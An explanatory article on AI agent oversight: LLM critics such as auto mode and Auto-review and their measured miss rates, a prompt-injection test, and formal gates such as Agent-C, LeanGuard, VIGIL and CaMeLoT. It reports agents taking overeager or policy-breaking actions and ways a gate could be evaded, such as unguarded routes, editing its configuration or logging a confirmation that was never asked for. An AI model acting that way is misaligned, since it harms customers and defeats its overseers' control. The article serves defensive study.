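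The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives the critic a short report of what changed, and keeps or discards the result according to the critic's verdict. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under Claude Code's auto mode and in 10.0% when Caper replaced auto mode's critic. On 102 tasks in which a requested tool also damaged a protected file, harm occurred in 62.7% under auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. The agent and the model behind the critic were the same in both arrangements, so the difference came from what the critic could read.

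These percentages count tasks in which harm occurred. They are not miss rates, because in many tasks the agent never attempts the harmful action. Without any approval step, harm occurred in 19.7% of the SABER tasks, although those runs used a different agent program from Claude Code. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode's critic on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than the Claude model Anthropic uses. Their study is good evidence that a critic needs to know a command's effects, but it is a poor guide to the miss rate of auto mode as customers run it.

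### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI instead uses a sandbox to decide which of Codex's actions need review. The sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. None of these actions need review. For actions the sandbox forbids, such as contacting a website or editing a file outside that folder, the agent must request permission. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of to the user.

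*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The critic reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

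Auto-review's critic receives more information than auto mode's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. This critic could find out where the name "abc123" came from, but it also reads the material that Anthropic removed for fear of manipulation.

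OpenAI's figures from April 2026, when the critic ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, were these:

- On real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, the critic approved 99.1%.
- On synthetic overeager actions its recall was 90.3%, so it missed 9.7%.
- On synthetic prompt injections its recall was 99.3%, so it missed 0.7%.

The last figure covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When all categories are included, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, recall falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the critic mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. They may be right, but that would put the test set's labels, and therefore the exact recall, in doubt.

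Subtracting the 99.1% from 100% also gives only an approximate false block rate, because it counts every user approval as correct. If OpenAI's employees approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the critic may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

### Why the two sets of figures cannot be compared

Anthropic reports that its reviewing model missed 17% of overeager actions, and OpenAI reports that Auto-review missed 9.7%. These figures don't establish that Auto-review misses fewer, because 9.7% lies within the 9–30% interval around Anthropic's figure. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases behind its figure, so readers can't calculate an interval for it.

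The bigger obstacle to comparing the results is that the companies measured different things. Anthropic used 52 real actions, while OpenAI wrote or adapted its cases because dangerous actions are too rare in its internal traffic. Each company also decided for itself what counts as dangerous. The two critics review different sets of actions, too. A command that deletes files within the project folder would go to auto mode's critic, but Codex could run it in the sandbox without review. If the deletion was a mistake, OpenAI's recall figure would not include it, since recall covers only actions that reach the critic.

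The false block rates also have different denominators, so which one looks best depends on the denominator used. Auto-review denied about 0.9% of the requests it received, but only 0.07% of all actions in the OpenAI snapshot, because most actions never reached it. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls in its employees' traffic.

Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace, where Auto-review does not check actions.

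Other developers publish less. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a critic that is also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from internal use, plus synthetic dangerous ones, but give no miss rate, and a buyer cannot tell from the block rate alone whether the critic blocks the right actions.

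### A direct comparison, and what zero successes means

One test ran the same attacks against both products. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

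Zero successes do not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves this chance at 5% or more satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 720, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The right bound is somewhere between the two. Both bounds are this reference's own calculations, and they apply only to attacks like those in the test.

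By the same rule, a developer who wants to show that a critic misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions must test it on about 300 independent examples without a single miss. Anthropic had collected 52 real examples. The company with the refund agent would need about 300 different bad refunds, and would probably have to invent most of them.

The zero is very weak evidence about how well auto mode's critic works. Trajectory Labs also ran the Claude models with all permission checks off, and on average 0.09% of attacks succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the critic had almost nothing to catch. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models, partly because the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

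The test is more informative for Codex. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so the sandbox and the critic together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the rate may have changed.

Neither company presents its critic as a guarantee. Attackers and agents can mislead both kinds of reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to give deterministic guarantees. They also say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its experiment suggests that this helps only if the person reads each command properly, which most of the 1,053 testers did not do.

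## How does a formal checker decide whether a plan obeys a rule?

A formal checker needs the plan as data, with every tool and argument spelled out. In Plan A, the refund agent proposes five actions for a customer c:

1. verify(c)
2. read_orders(c)
3. refund(c, 180)
4. refund(c, 190)
5. refund(c, 160)

The checker calculates what these actions would do and compares the outcome with the rules, rather than forming an opinion as a critic does. The same plan therefore gets the same verdict every time.

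### Simulating the plan

One method comes from automated planning, where researchers describe actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL model lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and its effects, the changes it makes. A plan validator applies the actions one by one to a model of the state. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator that checked several thousand plans for an international planning competition.

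The refund agent's model needs three facts about each customer: whether the agent has verified them, how much it has refunded them today, and whether a manager has approved going over the limit.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| verify(c) | none | verified(c) becomes true |
| read_orders(c) | verified(c) | none of the three facts changes |
| refund(c, x) | verified(c), and either approved(c) or total(c) + x ≤ 500 | total(c) rises by x |

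Only a manager can make approved(c) true, so none of the agent's actions has that effect.

Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from running action a in state s, which is undefined if a's preconditions fail in s. The validator starts from the initial state s₀ and computes s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan executable if all of these states are defined, and valid if the last state also satisfies the goal.

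| Step | Action | Total before | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify(c) | $0 | none | passes |
| 2 | read_orders(c) | $0 | c is verified | passes |
| 3 | refund(c, 180) | $0 | 0 + 180 = 180 ≤ 500 | passes |
| 4 | refund(c, 190) | $180 | 180 + 190 = 370 ≤ 500 | passes |
| 5 | refund(c, 160) | $370 | 370 + 160 = 530 ≤ 500 | fails |

Plan A is not executable in this model, and the validator can report the step and the condition that failed. VAL also suggests repairs for a flawed plan. Either getting a manager's approval before the last refund or reducing that refund to $130 would fix Plan A.

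The real refund tool would pay the $160. Step 5 fails only because someone wrote the company's limit into its precondition. In planning, preconditions usually describe what is possible rather than what is permitted, and a validator that modeled only the tool would pass Plan A.

Testing the conditions at each step is enough here because a refund total changes only when an action runs. VAL also handles quantities that change between actions, such as the charge in a spacecraft's battery. The charge might be above its minimum at the start and end of an interval but below it in the middle, so VAL has to solve for the times when the charge crosses the minimum.

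### Rules about the order of actions

Writing the identity rule as a precondition means repeating it for every action it covers. Temporal logic can express the rule once, as a condition on the whole trace. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define a version for traces that end, known as LTLf. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators that refer to later positions in the trace:

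- □φ means that φ holds at every position from now to the end.
- ◇φ means that φ holds at some position from now to the end.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some position from now on, and φ holds at every position before that one.

The rule "identity verified before any read or refund" becomes

(¬(read ∨ refund) U verify) ∨ □¬(read ∨ refund)

The left half requires a verification before any read or refund. The right half covers runs with no verification, read or refund, which the rule also allows. Plan A satisfies the left half because its first action is verification.

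Many people find it easier to look backwards from the restricted action. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, write rules for agents in this style, with a symbol for "at some earlier point":

□((read ∨ refund) → ◇⁻ verify)

Both formulas accept the same traces of the refund agent. In both, "verify" must mean that the agent successfully verified the customer whose order it is about to read. A version of this rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* therefore requires that the identity lookup returned no error and that the user it found owns the order.

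Some formulas can change meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ holds infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last position. But □(refund → ◇message) still requires a message to the customer after every refund. A checker with the complete Plan A can reject it under this rule because the plan ends without a message. A gate could not reject any of the three refunds under this rule, since the message might still come.

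To check a temporal rule, a program can turn it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one action at a time and remembers only which state it is in. The identity rule needs two states:

| Current state | verify | read or refund | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not verified (start) | go to Verified | no move: reject | stay |
| Verified | stay | stay | stay |

Plan A's first action moves the automaton to Verified, where it stays, so the plan passes. If the agent swapped the first two actions, the automaton would reject the read immediately. The automaton stores only whether a verification has happened, no matter how long the run is.

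The stricter version of the third rule, which bans all outside messages after the agent reads an order, also needs only two states. Plan A passes because it sends nothing. Schneider showed that several such monitors running side by side enforce all their rules, so the company can keep one small automaton per rule and add another without rewriting the rest.

Automata can express some rules that LTLf cannot. For example, "every second action must be a log entry" requires tracking whether the number of actions so far is odd or even. An automaton can do this with two states, but De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf cannot express this kind of counting. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, although the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Company rules are usually short enough that the larger size does not matter.

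### Rules about amounts

A plain automaton suits the daily limit badly. Counting in cents, it would need a separate state for every total from $0.00 to $500.00, which is 50,001 states. Schneider's alternative is to keep the total in a variable and attach a condition to the move:

refund(c, x) and (approved(c) or total(c) + x ≤ 500) → total(c) := total(c) + x

If the condition fails, the automaton has no available transition and rejects the action. In Plan A, the total goes from 0 to 180 to 370, and the automaton rejects the third refund because it would bring the total to 530. This check takes a few lines of ordinary code.

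A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can handle harder questions about amounts. Given a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic, it looks for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. One part of the solver assigns true or false to the conditions in the formula, and another checks whether any numbers fit that assignment.

If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the totals after each refund, the facts of Plan A are

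t₁ = 180, t₂ = t₁ + 190, t₃ = t₂ + 160, ¬approved

and the rule is

approved ∨ tᵢ ≤ 500, for i = 1, 2, 3

The rule holds for t₁ = 180 and t₂ = 370. For t₃ it requires either an approval, which the facts exclude, or 530 ≤ 500, which is false. The facts contradict the rule, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable and the checker rejects the plan.

The fact ¬approved is easy to forget. A solver can assign either value to a variable that the formula leaves open, so without this fact it would set "approved" to true and accept the plan. The checker has to add ¬approved explicitly when the records contain no approval.

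Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together. In Plan A, the core contains all three refunds, because removing any one of them brings the total back under $500. The gate blocks the $160 refund only because it is the one waiting to run. Li and colleagues use the core to show which call broke a rule and which earlier events matter. They also give the solver rules about order. On a finite trace, "the verification came at some earlier point" means that it came at step 1, or at step 2, and so on.

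The solver is most useful when the amounts are still unknown. Suppose the agent plans to refund three orders but has not yet read their prices, x, y and z. The checker can look for a counterexample by giving the solver the opposite of the rule, x + y + z > 500, along with any known limits on the prices. If no order costs more than $150, the solver proves that no counterexample exists, so the plan obeys the rule. If orders can cost up to $200, the solver might return 200, 200 and 150 as a counterexample.

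Plan B passes all of these checks, because none of the company's three rules mentions whether the customer complained.

### Plans that branch

Many plans depend on what the tools return. Suppose the agent plans to verify the customer, read three orders worth $180, $190 and $160, and refund each one that arrived damaged. Of the eight possible combinations of damaged orders, only the one in which all three are damaged breaks the limit, so a tester who tried the other seven would find no violation.

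Model checking covers all the combinations. The checker explores every situation the plan can reach, where a situation consists of the modelled state, the position in the plan and the current state of each rule's automaton:

1. It starts from the initial situation.
2. It applies the plan's next action and works out one new situation for each result the tool might return.
3. If an automaton has no move for the action, the checker stops and reports the path that led there as a counterexample.
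4. Otherwise it adds the new situations to its list, skips any it has already explored, and continues until none are left.

If the checker reaches the end of the list without finding a counterexample, the plan obeys the rules on every branch. In the example, the checker would report the path on which all three orders are damaged.

The list of possible states can become too long to check. Each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so a plan that handles 30 orders, each damaged or not, has 2³⁰ cases, or more than a billion. Having several agents work at once adds to the difficulty because the checker has to cover every combination of their states. If each agent can be in 1,000 states, three independent agents have a billion combinations. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

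The checker can reduce the number of cases by merging those whose differences no longer matter. If all 30 orders cost $20, the refund total can take only 31 values, and after each order the checker needs to store only the total so far. Another approach is to represent a large set of states with a single formula. An SMT solver can treat the 30 facts as unknowns and search directly for a combination whose refunds exceed $500. These methods often work well, but neither removes the exponential growth in the worst case.

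Checking one fixed plan avoids the problem, because there is only one state after each step. Checking Plan A's five actions against three rules takes at most 15 small tests, and doubling the plan's length doubles that maximum.

Checking every plan an agent might produce takes far more computation. Even ignoring arguments, the refund agent's four tools allow about a million sequences of ten actions (4¹⁰) and about a trillion sequences of 20. De Giacomo and Vardi report that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, and they show that a basic form of planning, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal, can be turned into this problem. Every known method for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

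Finding a strategy that obeys the rules whatever the tools return is harder still. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), De Giacomo and Vardi show that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for rules of length n.

Language models are also hard to verify as planners because nobody has a compact description of the plans they might propose, so a checker would have to allow for almost any sequence of actions. A gate checks only the action currently proposed, so it does not need to predict what the planner will do.

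### What a gate can guarantee

Write τₖ for the trace after the agent has carried out k actions, and suppose that three things are true:

1. The initial trace τ₀ complies with the rules.
2. Every action passes the gate before it runs.
3. The gate is sound: if a trace complies and the gate admits an action, the longer trace complies too, whatever result the action returns.

Then every trace τₖ complies.

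The proof is by induction on k. The claim holds for k = 0 by the first condition. Suppose it holds for some k, and the agent carries out one more action. That action passed the gate, by the second condition. Since τₖ complies, so does τₖ₊₁, by the third condition. A blocked action never runs, so it adds nothing to the trace. The claim therefore holds for every k.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) uses the same kind of argument for monitors that can halt a program. The monitor's state records exactly the actions it has let through, and the proof shows that this record always obeys the rule.

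The proof makes no assumption about the planner. It applies equally to a careful model, a confused one, and one that an attacker has hijacked. But it depends on several assumptions about everything around the planner:

- The agent has no route around the gate. If it can also issue refunds through a web page or a database command, the gate must cover those as well. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to include them all.
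- The gate can actually stop the action. An alert that arrives after the money has left does not count.
- The agent cannot change the gate, its rules or its stored trace. A coding agent that can edit the gate's configuration file breaks this assumption.
- The model of the actions is right, including the possible results. If a tool refunds "the full price of the order", the gate has to allow for every price the order might have.
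- Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. With $370 already refunded, two refunds of $100 checked at the same moment would each pass, since each alone brings the total to $470. Together they bring it to $570.
- The checker always reaches an answer, and its own code is correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that optimisations in VAL's code make it hard to see whether the program follows the intended meaning of PDDL.

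### What blocking cannot enforce

Schneider showed that a gate that can only block actions can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a checker can detect a breach of "refund within two days", but a gate cannot prevent it, because time passes even when the gate blocks every action.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule by blocking events only if every violation happens at an event it can prevent. One of the paper's example rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until that time has passed. Another requires delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this rule by blocking, because if the system does nothing, the violation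 happens at a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent.

A program can decide whether blocking can enforce a rule given as a finite automaton, although this problem is also PSPACE-complete. Basin and colleagues proved that no program can decide this in every case for rules given by context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures.

A monitor can do more if it may change the agent's actions as well as block them. Ligatti and colleagues compare monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert new ones, or do both, and they call those that can do both edit automata. They require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

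How much the extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. If it must release each acceptable action before it considers the next one, all four kinds enforce exactly the safety properties (provided that the program may attempt any sequence of actions). If an edit automaton may hold actions back, it can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished run. It waits until the actions so far obey the rule and then releases them together. In one example from *Edit Automata*, a market requires people to pay for the apples they take. The monitor holds back the taking until the payment arrives and then lets both through.

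The refund company could use this to require a ledger entry for every refund. If the agent proposes the refund first, a plain gate can either admit it and risk a refund without an entry, or block it and risk stopping an agent that was about to write one. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent writes the entry.

Holding actions back does not work when the agent needs the result before it can continue. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of an email. A monitor cannot pretend to send it, wait to see how the program handles the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because an unsent email gets no reply. Agents that choose each action after seeing the previous result are often in this position, so the limit to safety properties mostly still applies to them.

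Runs with no fixed end cause another problem. Suppose a rule requires the agent to eventually close every case it opens, and the agent always opens a new case before closing the previous one. The agent obeys the rule because it eventually closes each case, but at least one case is always open. A monitor that held back the agent's work until all the cases were closed would hold it back forever.

### Actions that run code

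All of these methods assume the checker knows what each action does. This is reasonable for refund(c, 160), but many agents can also run scripts, which may do almost anything. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every script, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all scripts have that property or none do.

The refund limit shows why. For any program P that makes no refunds, a script can run P and then refund $600. The script breaks the limit if and only if P finishes. A checker that always judged such scripts correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

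The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every script. Many scripts, such as one that renames three files, are easy to analyse. A sound checker has three main options for handling the rest.

It can refuse any script it cannot analyse. This is safe, but it makes a coding agent nearly useless.

A system can confine a script in a sandbox, as Codex does, with no access to the refund tool or the network. The gate then checks any request to act outside the sandbox as a separate action. Schneider describes a related method that rewrites a program before it runs, inserting a check in front of each sensitive instruction. He and Erlingsson built prototypes for Intel machine code and for Java. Without a safeguard of this kind, the gate can detect only that a script ran. Li and colleagues state that their system cannot observe computation inside an opaque script.

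The checker can instead over-approximate, which means assuming that the script does everything it might do. If an analysis shows that a script makes at most ten refunds of at most $20 each, the checker counts this as $200. If the customer has already received $100 today, the script can run. If the customer has received $370, the checker blocks the script because the total might reach $570. That could be a false block, since the script might have refunded only $40.

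Rice's theorem also does not stop the planner from supplying a proof. In proof-carrying code, which Schneider also discusses, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the rule. The checker only has to confirm that each step is correct, which is mechanical even when the proof was hard to find. People originally had to write these proofs by hand, but compilers could later produce them for certain rules. A checker that relies on this method has to refuse even a harmless script if the planner cannot supply a proof.

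## Which formal checkers have been built for language-model agents, and how well do they work?

Several formal checkers built since 2025 check each action a language-model agent proposes: AgentSpec (a rule language from 2025), Agent-C (from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*), VIGIL (Li and colleagues), and LeanGuard (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). CaMeLoT (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks a whole program before the agent starts.

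| System | What it checks | When | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action, against rules it triggers | Before each action | None proved |
| Agent-C | The proposed call, the trace and the tools' records | As the model generates each call, or just after | No call it passes breaks the rules |
| VIGIL | The trace with the proposed call added | Before each call | The verdict follows the rules exactly if the trace is complete |
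| LeanGuard | The proposed call, the trace and the company's records | Before each call | No call it passes breaks the rules, with a computer-checked proof about the deciding code |
| CaMeLoT | Every path through a program the planner wrote | Before the run | The model of an accepted program obeys the rules on every path |

### Rules triggered by a single action

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (such as a call to the refund tool), conditions to test, and a response (such as blocking the call). For the refund agent, a rule could block any refund above $500 that lacks a manager's approval. That rule would allow Plan A because each refund is under $500.

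According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents, such as household robots, and each rule took only milliseconds to evaluate. Developers of rival systems obtained lower figures. AgentSpec caught 34 of 72 violations in a test by Li and colleagues, and agents using it complied with company policy in 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks in the Agent-C experiments. Both groups had reason to choose tests that suited their own systems, but another plausible reason for the lower figures is that many of these violations depended on earlier events or on customer records.

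### How Agent-C constrains a tool call

Agent-C's rules can refer to earlier calls, their results, and the records that the tools access. One rule in its retail tests requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The trace may not contain the original payment method, so Agent-C looks it up with a read-only function that the tool's developers supply.

One test customer paid by credit card and insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make this refund even though its instructions contained the rule. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing such a call:

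1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C erases it and the model tries again.
3. Once the arguments are complete, Agent-C looks up the records that the rules mention.
4. It adds the call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logic, and gives both to Z3, an SMT solver.
5. If the solver finds no conflict, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C erases the whole call, back to the tool's name, and the model generates another. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message.

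If τ is the trace so far, a the proposed call and Ψ the specification, the solver decides whether

⟦τ, a⟧ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, which means that the trace could still continue in a way that obeys the rules. Under a rule that the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C therefore lets the agent open a file. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error. The proof that a whole run complies covers only runs that end without such an error.

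Agent-C cannot intervene during generation with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The published results for these two models therefore come from an ordinary gate with retries, which checks each complete call and prompts the model again if the call fails. Both methods achieved full compliance on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, but intervening during generation raised the safe success rate on retail tasks from 36.5% to 42.1% and cut the average output from 600 tokens to 359.

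The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another model. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the researchers added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Agent-C raised overall compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, it also raised GPT-5's task utility, which is the safe success rate, from 66.1% to 70.6%. The results on ordinary tasks were:

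| Model and domain | Compliance without Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Weighting the GPT-5 rows by the number of tasks gives a rise from 61.0% to 64.3%, so the paper's overall utility figures were apparently calculated differently. The gain is small either way. On 50 airline tasks, 4.8 percentage points is two or three tasks. Some of the gain may come from tasks the agent would otherwise have completed by breaking a rule.

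Weaker models gained more. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised safe success on retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% for AgentSpec and 9.6% for DynaGuard, a learned critic. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks, with 38.7% against 35.8%. Agent-C also increased this model's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### What 100% compliance means

In 100% of runs, Agent-C's traces obeyed the rules its developers wrote. The gate enforces those same rules, so any lower figure would have meant a mistake in the proof or the code. The experiment therefore mainly tests the implementation.

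In one respect the result is stronger than an ordinary measurement, because Agent-C's proof also covers calls that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold. By contrast, a critic that made no mistakes in 199 independent tasks could still have an error rate of about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

Agent-C's harm rate of 0% on the adversarial tasks adds little to its compliance result. In the study, a task counts as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so full compliance guarantees zero harm.

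An agent can also comply fully and still fail its task. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in every airline task but completed only 43.5% of them.

The check also doesn't establish that the trace is accurate. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit confirmation before an action. To make these rules checkable, the researchers gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the trace. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would still pass the check.

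### LeanGuard's proof and its evidence

LeanGuard tries to make both the checker's code and its evidence more trustworthy. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and a call passes only if

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred)

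The last condition prevents missing data from authorising a call. If LeanGuard cannot read an order's status, it blocks the refund.

Sankar and colleagues used temporal logic to define the meaning of these rules separately from the code. They proved that, for every possible history, the code gives the answer the definition requires. Lean checks the proof when a developer builds the policy, so no call needs its own proof.

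LeanGuard takes its evidence from the company's records and its own log, and it never treats text in a tool's output as proof that something happened. A customer's confirmation applies to one exact action and works only once. LeanGuard also logs each approved call before the tool runs, so when an agent proposes two refunds at almost the same moment, the check on the second can count the first.

The proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model stood in for a trusted confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong.

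Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records when running without LeanGuard, and none when running with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when agents were told only that a call had not run, and to 70.9% when they were also told which rule had failed. The smaller drop could be due to chance.

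A judging model checked the same runs against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback. An audit of the flags in the LeanGuard runs found that some were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements missing from the formal rules. LeanGuard's result of zero, like Agent-C's 100%, covers only the formal rules.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in this test had no permission to change anything, and their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On these tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

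LeanGuard's developers also used Lean to repair blocked calls. Lean searches for a small change to the arguments that preserves the user's intent, and proves that the new call obeys the rules. Lean found a proven repair for 88 of 252 recorded calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of an argument's value, taking a median of two milliseconds. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method. The developers have not yet given such repairs to a running agent.

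### Where VIGIL's errors come from

In VIGIL, a language model drafts formal rules from the instructions that come with an agent's skills, which are packages of documentation and scripts for particular kinds of work. A deterministic program makes every decision after that.

This program turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and an output. It then runs one Z3 query per rule to test whether the facts of the trace contradict that rule, as the facts of Plan A contradict the refund limit. VIGIL treats anything missing from the trace as not having happened, so a missing verification counts as a violation. A rule can also require two events to share a value, so that verifying one customer does not permit a refund to another.

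Li and colleagues compared four checkers on 152 recorded runs. Progent, one of the four, works from a list of permitted calls.

| Checker | Violations caught, of 72 | Acceptable runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a critic | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL missed 4% of the violations (95% Wilson interval: 1% to 12%) and wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable runs (5% to 19%). Its advantage over the critic depends on the type of violation. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, while the critic caught 297 with 34.

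VIGIL's errors arose outside the solver. In one case, it missed a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file, because both steps happened inside the script and did not appear in the trace. One false alarm involved a rule meant to cover only bulk changes to a calendar. The model that drafted the rule left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single event.

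Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, and 34 of its 44 alerts were real violations. In one, Databricks' instructions required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or outdated. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent carried on. VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per trace, of which the solver stage took 0.27 seconds. Most of the rest was spent drafting the rules, which a company could do once per skill.

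### Writing a program before acting

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection, has the planner write a program before it acts. Nikolaou and colleagues describe three components:

- The planner reads the trusted user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the values the program needs.
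- An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.

An instruction hidden in an email can change a value, such as an account number, but it cannot add a step to the program. The labels help protect against altered values because a policy can forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches each call. An agent could therefore complete a long investigation of a security alert before the interpreter blocks the last step for lack of approval. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs:

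1. It translates the program into a finite-state machine. A loop becomes a free choice between repeating and leaving.
2. It labels each state with the tools called so far and the sources of their arguments. A value derived from several sources takes the least trusted label among them.
3. A model checker called nuXmv tests the rules on every path.
4. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT explains the counterexample to the planner in words and asks for a repaired program. This continues until a program passes or the planner runs out of attempts.

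In one example, a program reads the messages in a channel, has the second model extract Bob's address from them, and sends a message to that address. The relevant rule is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

where AG means "at every point on every path". The address comes from the second model, whose output has the least trusted label, so the program breaks the rule. CaMeLoT can reject it before any tool reads a message.

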